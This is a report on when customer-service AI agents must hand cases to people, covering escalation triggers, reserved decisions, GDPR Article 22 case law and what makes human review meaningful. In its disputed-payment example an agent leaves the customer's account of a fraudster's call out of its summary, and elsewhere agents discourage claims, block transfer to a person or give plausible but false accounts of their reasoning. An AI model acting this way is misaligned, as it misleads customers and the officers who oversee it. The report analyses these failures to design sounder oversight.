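# When customer-facing AI agents must hand over to a person: employment, payment and legal matters

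## What is a handover from an AI agent to a person?

In a handover, an AI agent stops working on a customer's case and a person becomes responsible for it. Banks, shops, employers and online platforms need handovers because they now let software built on language models talk to the public, and some let it act on what people tell it. A request may need a person because the software can't handle it, or because the company or the law requires a person to decide it, even if the software could easily carry it out. The company has to notice such requests in time, find somebody who can settle them and pass the case on.

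### Software that answers and software that acts

Older customer service chatbots only answer questions. *AB 1609* (2026), an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection of a bill on customer service chatbots, describes two kinds. With a menu-based bot, the customer clicks through a fixed decision tree. A rule-based bot looks for keywords in the customer's message and returns a reply from a database of answers that people wrote in advance. A bad reply usually leaves the customer misinformed or annoyed.

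An *AI agent* here means software built on a language model that converses with a customer and can also act, for example by issuing a refund or closing an account. The model interprets what the customer writes in ordinary language and uses "tools", small programs that connect it to the company's systems, to look up an order, block a card or move money. *When Should Service Agents Reconsider?* (2026) similarly describes an agent that interprets complex requests and carries out consequential actions through such tools. The European Banking Authority, an EU agency, defines agentic AI in its *Risk Assessment Questionnaire* (2026) as AI that runs on large language models and performs specific actions with a high level of autonomy, within certain rules. Because an agent can act, it can make mistakes that a chatbot can't, such as wrongly closing an account, and correcting them takes more than an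 apology.

*Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Chinese company Alibaba has used both on its shopping platform Taobao. At first, a rule-based chatbot sorted incoming questions by type, and those it could not resolve went to a human worker. In May 2024, Alibaba developed an agent that could conduct standardized chats from beginning to end, but a designated worker still supervised each chat and remained responsible for its completion.

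The share of customer service that agents of this kind now handle is hard to estimate. At Alibaba, the agent was allowed to attempt less than 10 percent of chats in August 2024, but that figure is old and covers only one company. According to the EBA's *Rising application of AI in EU banking and payments sector* (2025), 55 percent of surveyed banks use general-purpose or agentic AI in consumer-facing processes. That share is of banks rather than conversations, and the uses counted include fraud detection and software that helps call-centre staff. In Britain, NatWest, Lloyds and Starling were still preparing for trials with retail customers at the end of 2025, according to Reuters' *Agentic AI race by British banks raises new risks for regulator* (2025).

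Most of the figures for 2026 come from customer surveys. Gartner (2026), a research and advisory firm, surveyed 3,566 customers in February and March. Among those who use generative AI, 58 percent had used it to complete a task on their behalf, and in dealings between businesses the figure was 74 percent. But much of this happens outside the company's own channels. According to IT-Online's *Customers prefer third-party GenAI that chatbots* (2026), a report on the same survey, customers were about three times as likely to have used a tool such as ChatGPT as the company's chatbot in their most recent service interaction, and use of company chatbots has shown no statistically significant change since 2022. So customers seem more ready to use software that acts for them than most companies are to provide it. None of these figures measures the share of contacts that agents handle, and anyone who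 quotes such a share should be able to say what was counted.

### Who counts as a customer

In this report, a *customer* is anyone with something at stake that a company's software can grant, withhold or take away. This includes a buyer returning shoes, a bank account holder, and a client who asks a law firm's agent about a lease. It also includes people who don't pay the company, such as a job applicant whom an agent interviews or a courier whose platform account an agent can suspend.

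Legislators tend to set a narrower scope. The Californian bill, as it stood in April 2026, applied only to businesses with more than $500 million in annual revenue and defined a customer as a natural person residing in the state. It covered service and support around the sale and delivery of goods and paid services, so it would not help a job applicant stuck in a loop with the same company's recruiting agent.

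### A disputed payment of €480

Suppose a cardholder opens her bank's app on a Saturday evening and writes that she did not make a €480 payment to an electronics shop. (The case and the bank's rules are invented.) The bank's agent checks her identity, finds the payment, and asks whether she still has the card and whether anyone else uses it. Then it blocks the card and orders a new one. The bank lets the agent do all of this alone because speed matters and an unnecessary block would inconvenience her for a few days.

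The next question is whether she gets her money back. The bank's log shows that somebody confirmed the payment on her phone. She may have bought something and forgotten, her son may have bought something, or a fraudster may have talked her into pressing the button. The bank has made the refund a *reserved decision*, one that the agent may prepare but only a person may take, so the agent must stop. It must not refuse the claim, even indirectly, for instance by saying that the bank does not normally refund confirmed payments, because many customers would read that as a no and give up.

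At this point the agent, or the system around it, decides that the case must go to a person. This decision is an *escalation*, and the event or condition that starts it is the *escalation trigger*. Here the trigger is the type of case. It could also have been the cardholder asking for a person, or low confidence, meaning that the system rates its own answer as likely to be wrong. Alibaba used several triggers at once. Monitoring software flagged chats in which the problem exceeded the agent's abilities or the customer had grown frustrated, and the supervising workers could also step in on their own judgement.

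An escalation becomes a handover only when a person receives the case. On Saturday evening the bank's disputes team is at home, so nobody has received the case that the system escalated. Until somebody does, the case rests on a *safe default*, an arrangement the bank has chosen so that waiting does the least harm. The card stays blocked, the claim stays open, and the bank charges no interest on the €480 and lets no deadline run against her. With a worse default, the claim would lapse after 48 hours without an answer, and the bank would have refused it without any person or system deciding to.

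When a disputes officer opens the case on Monday, she sees the *handover record*, the information that passes from the agent to the person, together with the log of the transfer. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists the minimum contents of such a package: the original request word for word, the progress so far including failed attempts, the reason for the escalation with its evidence, the saved state of the work, and a suggested next step clearly labelled as such. The exact wording of the request matters because a paraphrase can favour one outcome. "Customer disputes authenticated transaction" describes the same case as "I did not make this payment", but it already leans towards a refusal.

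An employee can receive the complete record of a case without understanding it. *Understanding-First AI Engineering* (2026) looks at three commercial products. Microsoft's Copilot Studio passes on the conversation history and relevant data, Intercom's Fin can add an AI-written summary, and Salesforce's Agentforce keeps the whole exchange in one email thread. None of these examples includes a test of whether the receiving employee has understood the case.

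Once the officer has taken the case, it is hers to decide. She can call the cardholder, ask the shop where it sent the goods, and pay or refuse. She is accountable within the bank for the result, but the bank remains responsible to the cardholder throughout, both for what its agent did on Saturday and for what its officer decides on Monday.

The agent could have gone wrong in two opposite ways. If it had explained that the log showed a confirmation and then closed the chat, that would have been a *missed escalation*, a case that the agent kept although a person should have had it. The Payments Association's *How AI-powered banking tools are failing vulnerable customers* collects comments from people who have experienced something similar. One was trying to pay a bill, but the bank's chatbot kept misunderstanding the request and would not transfer the customer to a person. These individual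 complaints show that the failure occurs, but not how often.

If the cardholder had only wanted to know when her new card would arrive, and the agent had put her in the queue for the disputes team, that would have been a *needless escalation*, meaning a case sent to a person although the agent could properly have finished it. This is the less harmful error for her, but it adds expense and lengthens the wait for somebody with a real dispute. Deloitte Digital's *2026 Global Contact Center Survey* (2026) puts the average cost of a contact with a human representative at $7.80, up from $6.70 in 2024. If the agent and its information stay the same, a bank that makes its triggers more sensitive will generally miss fewer cases but send more needless ones.

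Companies often track the *containment rate* instead, which is the share of conversations that end without a person taking part. This includes conversations that customers abandon with their problem unsolved. The cardholder who reads the remark about confirmed payments and closes the app in frustration counts as contained. The gap between containment and resolution may well be large. In Deloitte's survey, consumers who had used self-service of any kind estimated that it resolved their issues less than a third of the time. These estimates are guesses from memory, and Deloitte advises companies on contact centres, but they do suggest that a high containment rate needs checking.

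### Three duties that are easy to confuse

"There must be a human in the loop" can mean at least three things, and the cardholder's case separates them.

*Access on request* is a duty to connect a customer with a person when the customer asks for one. The Californian bill proposed that large businesses make a good faith effort to do this within 15 minutes during business hours. Deadlines vary considerably between sets of rules. Public demand for access on request is strong. In Gartner's survey, 87 percent of customers called the option of a human essential where a company uses generative AI. *AI Consumer Research*, a study for Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), surveyed 5,026 people in April 2026 and found that 59 percent were highly concerned that AI in financial services would leave them unable to discuss their needs with a real person.

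The duty starts when the customer requests a person, whatever the subject, and it guarantees a conversation but not necessarily a result. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection summarises the bill's definition of a customer service agent as a natural person who provides service or support on the company's behalf. Under that definition, the person doesn't need authority to reverse anything. Supporters of the bill, however, argued that it would give frustrated consumers a human who could resolve their problems.

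*Prior approval* is a duty to have a person take or approve a decision before it has effect. It applies to certain kinds of decision, whether or not the customer asks for it or knows about it. If such a duty covers refusals of disputed payments, the officer must approve each refusal before it reaches the cardholder, even if the agent was polite and well-informed on Saturday.

*Review after the decision* is a duty to have a person reconsider an automated decision when the affected person contests it. By then the decision may have been in force for weeks. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation provides for this sort of human intervention for some *solely automated decisions*, which are decisions taken without *meaningful human involvement*. Involvement is meaningful when the person taking part has the information, competence, time and authority to change the result. How much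 of each is enough is a separate legal question.

A company can do well on one of these and badly on the others. Suppose a bank connects any customer who types "person" to an employee within four minutes, but the agent has already refused the customer's €480 claim and the employee can only read the refusal aloud. This bank provides only access to a person. Suppose a second bank has an experienced officer study every claim before it sends a refusal, but publishes no telephone number and treats her decision as final. This bank would satisfy a duty of prior approval, but the cardholder cannot ask anyone what the decision means or have it reviewed if the officer made a mistake.

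At a third bank, the agent refuses claims by itself within seconds, and an officer with full authority to pay examines the case afresh whenever a customer objects. This is proper review, but it helps only customers who object, and the cardholder is €480 short until it is over. Whether any of the three banks has broken a rule depends on which of the duties applies to it for this decision.

A company's handovers need a trigger for each duty. A button marked "talk to a person" can start access on request, and it can also start a review if it leads to the right person. It cannot trigger prior approval, because the cardholder cannot ask for a person to check a refusal she has not yet received. So the bank has to decide beforehand which decisions the agent must bring to a person without being asked.

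## Which decisions should never be left to an AI agent alone?

A company can work out which decisions need a person by asking six questions about each thing its agent can do. The questions cover most of the reasons people give for wanting a person to decide. Some people reject any fixed list of reserved decisions, but they still have to say how they would handle the cases these questions identify.

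### Six tests for a reserved decision

The first consideration is how seriously the decision affects the person. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to a solely automated decision that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Huq (2020), in *A Right to a Human Decision*, calls this the most important version of such a right so far. Refusing someone a mortgage meets the test, unlike refusing a discount code. Suspending a courier's platform account for a week falls in between, because her legal status may not change but she loses a week's income.

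The company should also ask whether it could undo the harm after finding the mistake. A bank can lift a wrongful card block in a minute, but it can rarely recover a large transfer once the recipient has moved the money abroad. Reversing a decision does not always undo the harm. If a bank wrongly withholds a customer's rent payment and she loses her flat, releasing the money later does not get the flat back.

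Another test is whether the written rules settle the case. Suppose a lender's policy allows staff to waive a late fee "in exceptional circumstances", and a customer missed the date because his daughter was in intensive care. If two experienced employees could read the same file and policy and reasonably disagree, the decision probably requires discretion. Cases can also fall outside a rule that looks complete. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) gives the example of software that calculates the risk of a medical treatment on the assumption that blood transfusions are available. That calculation works for most patients but would be wrong for a Jehovah's Witness who refuses transfusions.

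Some decisions are reserved for a licensed or authorised person. A tenant who asks a law firm's agent whether to sign a lease is asking for legal advice, which in many places only a qualified lawyer may give. Where that is the case, the agent may not give the advice, however good it would be.

Sensitive data, such as information about health or religion, is another reason for caution. If an employee tells a scheduling agent that she needs Thursdays free for chemotherapy and the agent refuses, it has used her diagnosis in a decision about her work. The test concerns decisions that rest on such data, so an agent can still move a dental appointment without involving a person.

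The last test is whether the customer is vulnerable or in distress. If a widow asks a bank's AI agent to close her husband's account and adds that she doesn't see how she will go on, she needs to speak to a person, even though closing the account is routine. This test depends on the customer, not the type of decision, so a company cannot apply it in advance. Its system has to detect the signs during the conversation.

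The licence test is conclusive by itself. The others are matters of degree, so the company has to choose a threshold for each. Most of them also apply only to granting a request or only to refusing it. Granting a disputed refund costs the bank some money, whereas refusing it may leave a customer unable to pay her rent. With a risky transfer, the danger lies in doing what the customer asks.

The table applies the tests to six invented decisions.

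| Decision | Tests it meets | What the agent may do alone | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refund €20 for a late parcel under a written rule | Normally none | Pay the refund | Agent |
| Close a bank account on suspicion of fraud | Serious effect; discretion | Pause outgoing payments briefly | Person |
| Reject a job applicant after an interview | Serious effect; discretion; sometimes sensitive data | Collect answers and arrange dates | Person |
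| Make a settlement offer to a customer injured by a product | Serious effect; hard to undo; discretion; authorised person; health data | Collect receipts and the customer's account of events | Person |
| Give a payment break to a borrower who writes that he can't cope | Serious effect; discretion; customer in distress | Stop reminders and grant any break that the written policy allows | Person, if the answer may be no |
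| Send €9,000 to a new payee while a caller tells the customer what to press | Hard to undo; vulnerable customer | Hold the payment and warn the customer | Person |

In most rows, the agent can take a quick, reversible step to protect the customer while she waits. The bank should treat pausing payments and closing an account as separate decisions, not as milder and harsher versions of one measure.

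### Four ways to draw the line

The simplest approach is a fixed list of decisions that a person must make. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) quotes Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, whose 2021 text required federal agencies to have a human make the final decision wherever the likely impact was high or very high. Employees, auditors and customers can all read a list and check whether the company followed it without knowing anything about the model. A list also does not depend on the agent's estimate of its own ability, so an agent that is confident but wrong must still hand the case over. Managers cannot reduce handovers in a busy month by adjusting a setting. The drawback is that an obvious case waits as long as a hard one, and an officer who approves 200 obvious cases a day will probably stop reading them.

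A threshold based on the expected cost of error wastes less of a reviewer's time than a list that sorts claims by size. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate*, model an agent that weighs the expected cost of a wrong decision against the cost of a person's attention, and hands over when it is too uncertain given the stakes. Such an agent can approve a straightforward €5,000 claim at once but pass a very odd €50 claim to a person. A list that sorts by size would send the first to a person and leave the second to the agent.

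The difficulty is deciding whose costs to count. In DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju's model, the human who delegated the task bears both costs. In customer service, the company delegates, but the customer bears much of the loss. Suppose an officer's review of the cardholder's disputed €480 payment costs the bank €8. If a wrongful refusal counts as a loss of €480, the agent should refuse alone only when it is at least 98 percent sure that refusing is right. If the bank counts only the €20 it expects to spend on handling her complaint, 60 percent is enough. A bank could therefore follow this arithmetic faithfully and still refuse many honest customers.

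The agent's estimate of its own certainty may also be poor. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested eight language models on tasks that included loan approval and found overconfidence in 66 percent of the combinations of model and condition. Newer, stronger models may do better, but a company would have to measure that for its own agent. The model also treats the human's preference as the right answer, so it cannot show whether the person who receives the case decides it well.

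Kaminski and Urban (2021), in *The Right to Contest AI*, argue for a third position, that individuals should have a right to contest automated decisions. They model it on due process, the fair procedure that American law requires of the state, and want it in addition to rules that apply before a system goes into use. The strongest case for this right is that most people will accept the automated decisions they receive, and get them at once, while scarce human attention goes to those who object. Objectors also bring facts that the company did not have. And because the person affected decides whether to object, the company can't adjust this trigger for review as it can a threshold. But the right does little for somebody who doesn't know that a decision has gone against her, or who can't wait for a review because she needs to buy food this week.

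The fourth position requires no human and makes companies accountable for results. Tschider's *Humans Outside the Loop* proposes shifting liability from the humans in the loop to those outside it, since people in the organisations that create AI products make many of the choices that lead to harm. The Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank, applies a similar idea to customer service. Its *California bill would impose rigid limits on A.I. customer service chatbots* (2026) asks legislators to judge companies by whether customers get their problems solved, whether by a person or a machine. If a bank has to pay in full for every wrongful refusal, it has a reason to put officers wherever they prevent losses and remove them where they don't. The bank knows far better than any legislator where officers prevent losses, and it can change where it puts them when the software improves.

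This works only if injured people can find out and prove what happened. Tschider describes how contract terms that limit liability and the difficulty of tracing a harm to its origin already make claimants less likely to recover anything. A rejected applicant may never learn why she was rejected. Reason Foundation itself complains that the March version of the Californian chatbot bill would be hard to enforce because companies need not log their response times. A standard based on outcomes would have the same problem unless companies had to log outcomes.

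When harm can't be undone, the right to contest a decision comes too late and compensation is a poor substitute, which leaves the list or a very cautious threshold. For small, reversible decisions, having a person approve them first mostly adds delay, and a good route to contest the result seems enough. The Californian bill fits none of the four positions. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Customer service chatbots* (2026), the June version gives customers access to a person but doesn't reserve any decision for that person.

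### Is there a right to a human decision?

Some people make a stronger claim, that everyone is entitled to have a person decide about them. They appeal mainly to accountability, the value of being heard, and mercy in cases that the people who wrote the rules did not foresee. Huq, a law professor at the University of Chicago, examines a wide range of such arguments and concludes that none justifies a general right. He is writing about public authorities that use machine learning for matters such as welfare and bail, so his arguments need some adapting to apply to a bank or a shop.

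The case for being heard is clearest in a story that Huq takes from the data scientist Cathy O'Neil. Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman, lost her chance of federal housing assistance after an automated background check wrongly flagged her. The error came to light only because one conscientious person looked into it. Huq finds the story troubling, but he holds that a mistake in one case is not by itself a legal or moral wrong, and that the question is whether the system was flawed. He adds that a reviewer who can correct Taylor's result can also overturn correct decisions, and that there is no reason to expect the people who appeal to be the ones with good grounds. Wealth and social class may better predict who appeals. In his view, a new fact changes nothing where the law already fixes which facts count, and if the system lacks a fact that matters, the authority should add it for everybody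 instead of correcting one case at a time.

The last two replies are weaker in the cardholder's case. No rule lists every fact that might show a fraudster talked her into pressing a button, and the bank cannot collect beforehand what only she knows. But in 2020 Huq had in mind programs that classify people by set variables, whereas an AI agent can now ask her what happened and take in an answer in her own words. The bank therefore no longer needs a person merely to receive her side of the story. But telling it helps her only if it can change the result. An agent or employee with no power to depart from the bank's rules gives her no more of a hearing than a paper form would.

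A human decision-maker does not always treat people with more respect, either. Huq points out that it can be humiliating to have a powerful stranger rank you in a few minutes, and that the stranger may dislike you. The law professor Cary Coglianese agrees in *A Right to a Better Decision*, his reply to Huq in The Regulatory Review. He adds that buyers and sellers who need eBay's automated tool for settling disputes are apparently more likely to return than customers who never had a dispute. This is suggestive, but people in a dispute over a parcel have less at stake than people who have lost a job or an account. Huq suspects that the wish for a human may be little more than an aesthetic preference. That may be a fair reason to deny a legal right against the state, but a company that wants to keep its customers still has to take their preferences seriously.

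Accountability is a reason to give a decision to a person only if she has the power to change it. A person can explain her reasons, and her employer can discipline her if they are bad, whereas nobody can discipline software. But putting a person in the loop can also supply somebody to blame. Crootof and colleagues describe the 2017 collision of the American destroyer USS John McCain, which killed ten sailors. The ship's new navigation system had allowed helmsmen to transfer steering control without realising it. The Navy blamed the captain and charged him with homicide, then set aside almost $500 million to fit its destroyers with a modified version of that system. An officer who signs refusals written by an AI agent, at a pace she did not choose, is in something like the captain's position.

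Huq argues that mercy cannot be the basis of a right because nobody is entitled to it. That is correct, but a company can still choose to keep somebody who is able to make exceptions, even if no customer can demand one. Huq himself thinks machines are unsuited to decisions with an ethical element, which is close to the test of discretion above. He treated this as a technical limit, but that is harder to defend on technical grounds alone now that language models produce fluent answers to ethical questions. A better defence may be that somebody with standing in the company should be responsible for the choice to bend its rules.

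However, people are slow, disagree with one another and are often wrong. Huq cites American federal sentencing, where differences between judges rose sharply, and in some jurisdictions almost doubled, after the Supreme Court made the sentencing guidelines non-binding in 2005. Crootof and colleagues describe how Michigan's unemployment agency used a system called MIDAS to accuse people of fraud. It sent questionnaires to mailboxes that often nobody was checking, and when no reply came it began to take money from wages and tax refunds. A later audit found that 93 percent of the fully automated accusations were wrong, as were 44 percent of those a person had reviewed. The reviewed cases may have differed from the rest, so the gap does not measure the effect of human review. The fully automated process was indefensible, but with 44 percent of reviewed accusations wrong, the agency's human review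 was not an adequate remedy.

Solove and Matsumi (2023), in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, object to the inference that machines will decide better because people are flawed. They argue that decisions about human beings involve special emotional and moral considerations that a simple comparison of flaws does not capture. Crootof and colleagues warn legislators against the "MABA-MABA trap", though they take no side on whether to delegate. The name comes from old engineering lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". A legislator who notices that software handles context badly adds a person who handles it well, expecting the strengths of both, but the result may just as easily combine a slow human with an inflexible program.

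They also separate nine roles for such a person, including correcting errors, giving reasons, protecting dignity, bearing responsibility and slowing things down. These distinctions clarify much of the dispute. If the officer is there to correct errors, the bank should judge her by accuracy figures and remove her if she makes the results worse. If she is there to give the cardholder a hearing or to take responsibility, a somewhat higher error rate might be acceptable, though the bank ought to know how high it is. Huq's evidence mostly weakens the case for the corrective role. He would replace the right to a human decision with a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision", meaning one made by a system that meets proper standards for its data and performance.

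Adams-Prassl (2026), in *The Right to a Human Decision*, criticises the existing GDPR right as harshly as Huq does and thinks it has failed on all counts, from accuracy to dignity. But he wants more human involvement, placed before, after and above the loop as well as in it. For a bank, this might mean that people write the refund policy, hear objections and monitor the pattern of refusals across thousands of customers. This is persuasive for decisions the bank makes in bulk, but it helps the cardholder less if her case is unusual and her rent is due on Monday. That is a reason to keep the decision to refuse her refund on the reserved list, even without a general right to a human decision.

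### When the person sees only the agent's summary

In practice, preparing a decision reserved for a person is hard to separate from making it, because whoever prepares the case chooses which facts to put first and which to leave out.

According to AUSPUBLAW's *Reason Giving Without Reasoners* (2025), Nevada intended to have software read the hearing transcript and evidence in contested unemployment claims and recommend whether to approve, deny or modify each claim. A human referee would review each recommendation, and the state hoped to cut the process from three hours to five minutes. The referee would formally make every decision. But an hour's hearing produces roughly 9,000 words of transcript, and few people can read even a quarter of that in five minutes. A referee who kept to the target would be judging the recommendation with little knowledge of the case.

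The plan also makes agreement much easier than disagreement. A referee who agrees just signs the document, while one who disagrees has to revise it, and the department then investigates the discrepancy. Even a conscientious referee with a full waiting list will feel pressure to sign. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making*, a report that predates today's AI agents, warned that people may approve what a computer has prepared because they lack the time, context or skills to do otherwise, or may follow its advice in order to reduce their own responsibility.

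Suppose the disputes officer reads this summary: "Customer confirmed the payment on her own phone. Her son has used the card before. Recommend refusal." Every statement may be true, but the cardholder also told the agent that a man from "the bank's security team" was on the line when she confirmed the payment. The agent left this out because the refund policy has no field for phone calls. Even an experienced, careful officer with full authority to pay will refuse the claim, because she has no way of noticing the omission.

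So the bank has to limit what counts as preparation. The agent can safely collect the documents, sort them by date and check the sums. Choosing which facts matter is already part of the decision, at least where the written rules don't settle the case. The officer should read the cardholder's own words before seeing any recommendation, and be able to phone the cardholder. This takes longer than approving a summary, and if the bank gives the officer only enough time to sign, it has in effect left the refusal to its agent.

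## When does a person's part in a decision count as human intervention?

A bank officer who signs what an AI agent has prepared may not count, in law, as having made the decision. Under Article 22 of the EU's GDPR, a person's part matters at two points. Before a decision takes effect, a person's involvement can keep it from being solely automated, but this requires officers who study each file. Afterwards, the customer may be entitled to have a person reconsider a decision that software made alone, so the bank needs a way for customers to reach an officer.

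### What Article 22 prohibits

The leading judgment is the Court of Justice of the EU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), better known as SCHUFA, after the German credit agency whose scoring it concerned. Article 22 of the GDPR applies when there is a decision, it is based solely on automated processing, and it has legal effects on the person or affects her in a similarly significant way.

The GDPR does not define "decision", and the Court reads the word broadly. It relied on recital 71, part of the regulation's explanatory preamble, under which a decision may include a "measure". The recital's examples are the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruitment without human intervention. An AI agent can therefore take a decision without announcing one. If a bank's software closes an account, or lets a cardholder's claim lapse because nobody answered it within 48 hours, the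 bank would struggle to argue that it had not made a decision.

A decision has legal effects when it changes someone's rights or legal status. Refusing the cardholder's €480 claim probably has such effects if the law entitles her to the money. The phrase "similarly significant" is vaguer. The factors in the European data protection authorities' guidelines on automated decisions, revised in 2018, are how strongly a decision affects a person's circumstances, behaviour or choices, how long the effect lasts, and whether the decision excludes or discriminates against the person.

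The Court held that Article 22 prohibits such decisions in principle, although it is worded as a "right not to be subject to" them, and that a company can break it even if nobody objects. A company therefore has to work out whether its agent's decisions fall under Article 22 before it switches the agent on.

### The exceptions and their price

The prohibition has three exceptions. A company may make a solely automated decision if it is necessary to enter into or perform a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented.

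The contract exception is the one companies most want to use, but it requires automation to be "necessary", which is a strict test. Under the authorities' guidelines, lower cost alone doesn't make automation necessary, and it also matters whether a less intrusive method would work. An employer with tens of thousands of applications for one job may, according to the guidelines, need software to sift out the irrelevant ones. A bank with forty disputed payments a day would struggle to make the same argument.

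Laws that authorise automated decisions often concern fraud or tax evasion, which recital 71 mentions. Under the same recital, automated decisions should not concern a child. Consent must relate to the automated decision itself, so a customer who ticks a box to open a chat has not agreed to let the agent refuse her a loan.

A company that relies on a contract or on consent must at least let the customer obtain human intervention, express her point of view and contest the decision. The Court held in SCHUFA that a national law authorising the decision must provide for the same three rights. This human review takes place after the decision. Under the authorities' guidelines, the reviewer needs the authority and ability to change the result, and should thoroughly assess all the relevant data, including anything the customer has added. A call-centre employee who can only read the refusal aloud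 would not meet this standard.

A bank can therefore lawfully have its agent refuse claims in two ways. It can involve a person properly before each refusal, which takes the refusals outside Article 22, or it can qualify for an exception and offer a proper review afterwards. Having an employee click "approve" on every refusal doesn't meet the requirements of either.

### When the recommendation is already the decision

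The SCHUFA judgment closed off one way of avoiding the article. A lender refused a loan to a woman, called OQ in the judgment, after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. When she asked how SCHUFA had arrived at her score, it described its methods in broad terms but withheld the details as trade secrets. It also argued that it made no decisions itself, because its business customers decided on contracts.

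The Court disagreed. The German court that referred the case had found that banks refuse a consumer's loan application in almost all cases when the score is insufficient. Where a lender "draws strongly" on a score, the Court held, calculating the score is itself a decision under Article 22. It reasoned that the law would otherwise have a gap. The agency, which knows how it calculated the score, would not have to explain it to the applicant because it had made no decision. The lender would owe the applicant an explanation but could not give one, because it generally doesn't know how the score was calculated.

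According to Verfassungsblog (2023), a blog on constitutional law, nobody seriously disputed that refusing credit is the kind of decision Article 22 covers, or that SCHUFA produced its scores automatically. It was less clear whether a score counts as a decision, and the Court settled this by relying on what the German court had found about lenders' behaviour. The outcome therefore depends on how people use the score. If lenders glance at a score and often override it, it might not be a decision, even if the same software produced it.

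Among companies that use AI agents, the judgment applies most directly to those that sell assessments of people to other companies. If a recruitment firm's agent interviews applicants and sends employers a score out of ten, and the employers reject nearly everyone who scores below six, the firm may be making solely automated decisions even though it does not reject applicants itself.

The judgment is less conclusive when the same bank runs the agent and employs the officer. The Court was concerned with a gap between two of three parties, and there is no such gap inside one bank, which answers for both the recommendation and the refusal. But the reasoning still makes it difficult for the bank to call the agent's work "preparation" when the officer follows it nearly every time. A high rate of agreement does not settle the matter, because a careful officer should agree about 97 times in 100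 with an agent that is right about 97 claims in 100. It also depends on whether the officer would have noticed the three or so claims that the agent got wrong.

### Explaining the decision so that the customer can contest it

A customer who doesn't know why a company refused her can't say much when she contests the refusal. In the Court of Justice of the EU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile phone company refused a woman, CK, a contract for €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit firm Dun & Bradstreet had found her insufficiently creditworthy. The firm later told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", which didn't explain the result. According to the Austrian court, the firm's information even suggested that she was creditworthy.

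The Court held that people have a genuine right to an explanation of the procedure and principles *actually applied* to their data. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, so the company can't just send a complex formula or describe every step of the calculation. It might be enough to tell the customer how much the result would have changed with different personal data. The bank could tell the cardholder, for example, that it would have paid if the confirmation had come from a phone she had never used before. If a company objects that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the information to the authority or court, which decides how much the customer may see.

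The words "actually applied" are hard to satisfy with an agent built on a language model. When asked why it refused a claim, the agent can write a plausible answer that has little to do with how it reached the refusal. A bank that passes this answer on may unknowingly be giving the customer a false explanation. It is safer for the bank to have the agent apply a written rule to recorded facts, log the rule and the facts at the time, and build the explanation from the log. If a bank can't reconstruct the reasons for a kind of decision this way, it has a strong case for not leaving such decisions to the agent.

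### What makes human involvement "meaningful"

Whether a decision is solely automated depends on the reviewer, and three sets of rules describe what she must do. The rules overlap considerably, but they differ in how detailed they are and in the consequences if she doesn't meet them.

The oldest test is in the European authorities' guidelines. Under them, a company can't avoid Article 22 by "fabricating" human involvement, for instance by having an employee routinely apply the software's output without any real influence on the result. The oversight must be more than a "token gesture". The person who carries it out must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. The guidelines are not binding. The Court cited them in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, but about explanations, so it did not endorse this test there. National judges have applied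 similar reasoning, notably in Dutch cases about platform drivers.

The UK used to have the same Article 22 as the EU, but Eduverse's *Automated individual decision-making* notes that the UK has replaced it with Articles 22A to 22D, which come from the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Under the new articles, a decision is solely automated if there is no meaningful human involvement in taking it. Anyone judging whether involvement was meaningful must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached by profiling, meaning automated evaluation of a person's characteristics or behaviour. The Act doesn't list what a reviewer must know or do, but ministers can make regulations that classify particular kinds of involvement as meaningful or not.

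That leaves much of the practical detail to the regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO). The ICO's *Rights related to automated decision making including profiling* describes the repealed article, under which companies needed an exception, so it is no longer a safe guide to when automation is allowed. The ICO's older advice on AI is more useful on the reviewer's role. The ICO expected reviewers to weigh up and interpret the AI's recommendation, consider other factors, and have the authority and competence to go against the recommendation. A British company could treat these expectations as a sensible minimum, but it should check them against guidance that refers to the new articles.

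California has the most detailed wording. The California Privacy Protection Agency's regulations cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making in significant decisions about matters such as lending, housing, employment and healthcare. Technology falls outside this definition if a person knows how to interpret and use its output, reviews and analyses that output together with any other relevant information, and has the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis. Businesses that already use such technology for significant decisions have until 1 January 2027 to comply.

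| | European guidelines | United Kingdom | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer's knowledge | Competence to change the decision | Not defined in the Act; older ICO advice asks for competence | Knows how to interpret and use the output |
| Reviewer's authority | Can change the decision | Not defined in the Act; older ICO advice asks for authority to go against the recommendation | Can make or change the decision on the basis of her own analysis |
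| Actual review | Considers all the relevant data and has real influence on the result | The Act asks how far profiling produced the decision; older ICO advice asks her to weigh up the recommendation | Analyses the output and any other relevant information |
| If the involvement falls short | Prohibited unless an exception applies | Generally allowed for ordinary data, with safeguards | Allowed, with notice and usually a right to opt out or appeal |

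California's requirement about knowledge is the most useful of these for a company that uses AI agents, because "competence" can easily be read as competence in the subject alone, such as lending or fraud. An experienced lending officer may still misread the agent's output if she doesn't know that its "confidence: 93%" has never been tested against real outcomes, or that its summaries leave out anything for which the form has no field.

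There is little disagreement that the person must have authority to overrule the agent, and this is the easiest requirement to meet formally. A bank can write that authority into its officers' job descriptions. But officers may not feel free to use it if disagreeing with the agent takes more work than agreeing, as in Nevada's plan. Experiments in which reviewers approve whatever they see are another reason not to rely on the job description.

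Actual review is the hardest to prove, because none of the three requires a minimum time per case or a minimum number of disagreements. But considering all the relevant data takes at least as long as reading them, so a company can test its own arrangement by comparing the time its officers spend on a typical file with the time needed to read it.

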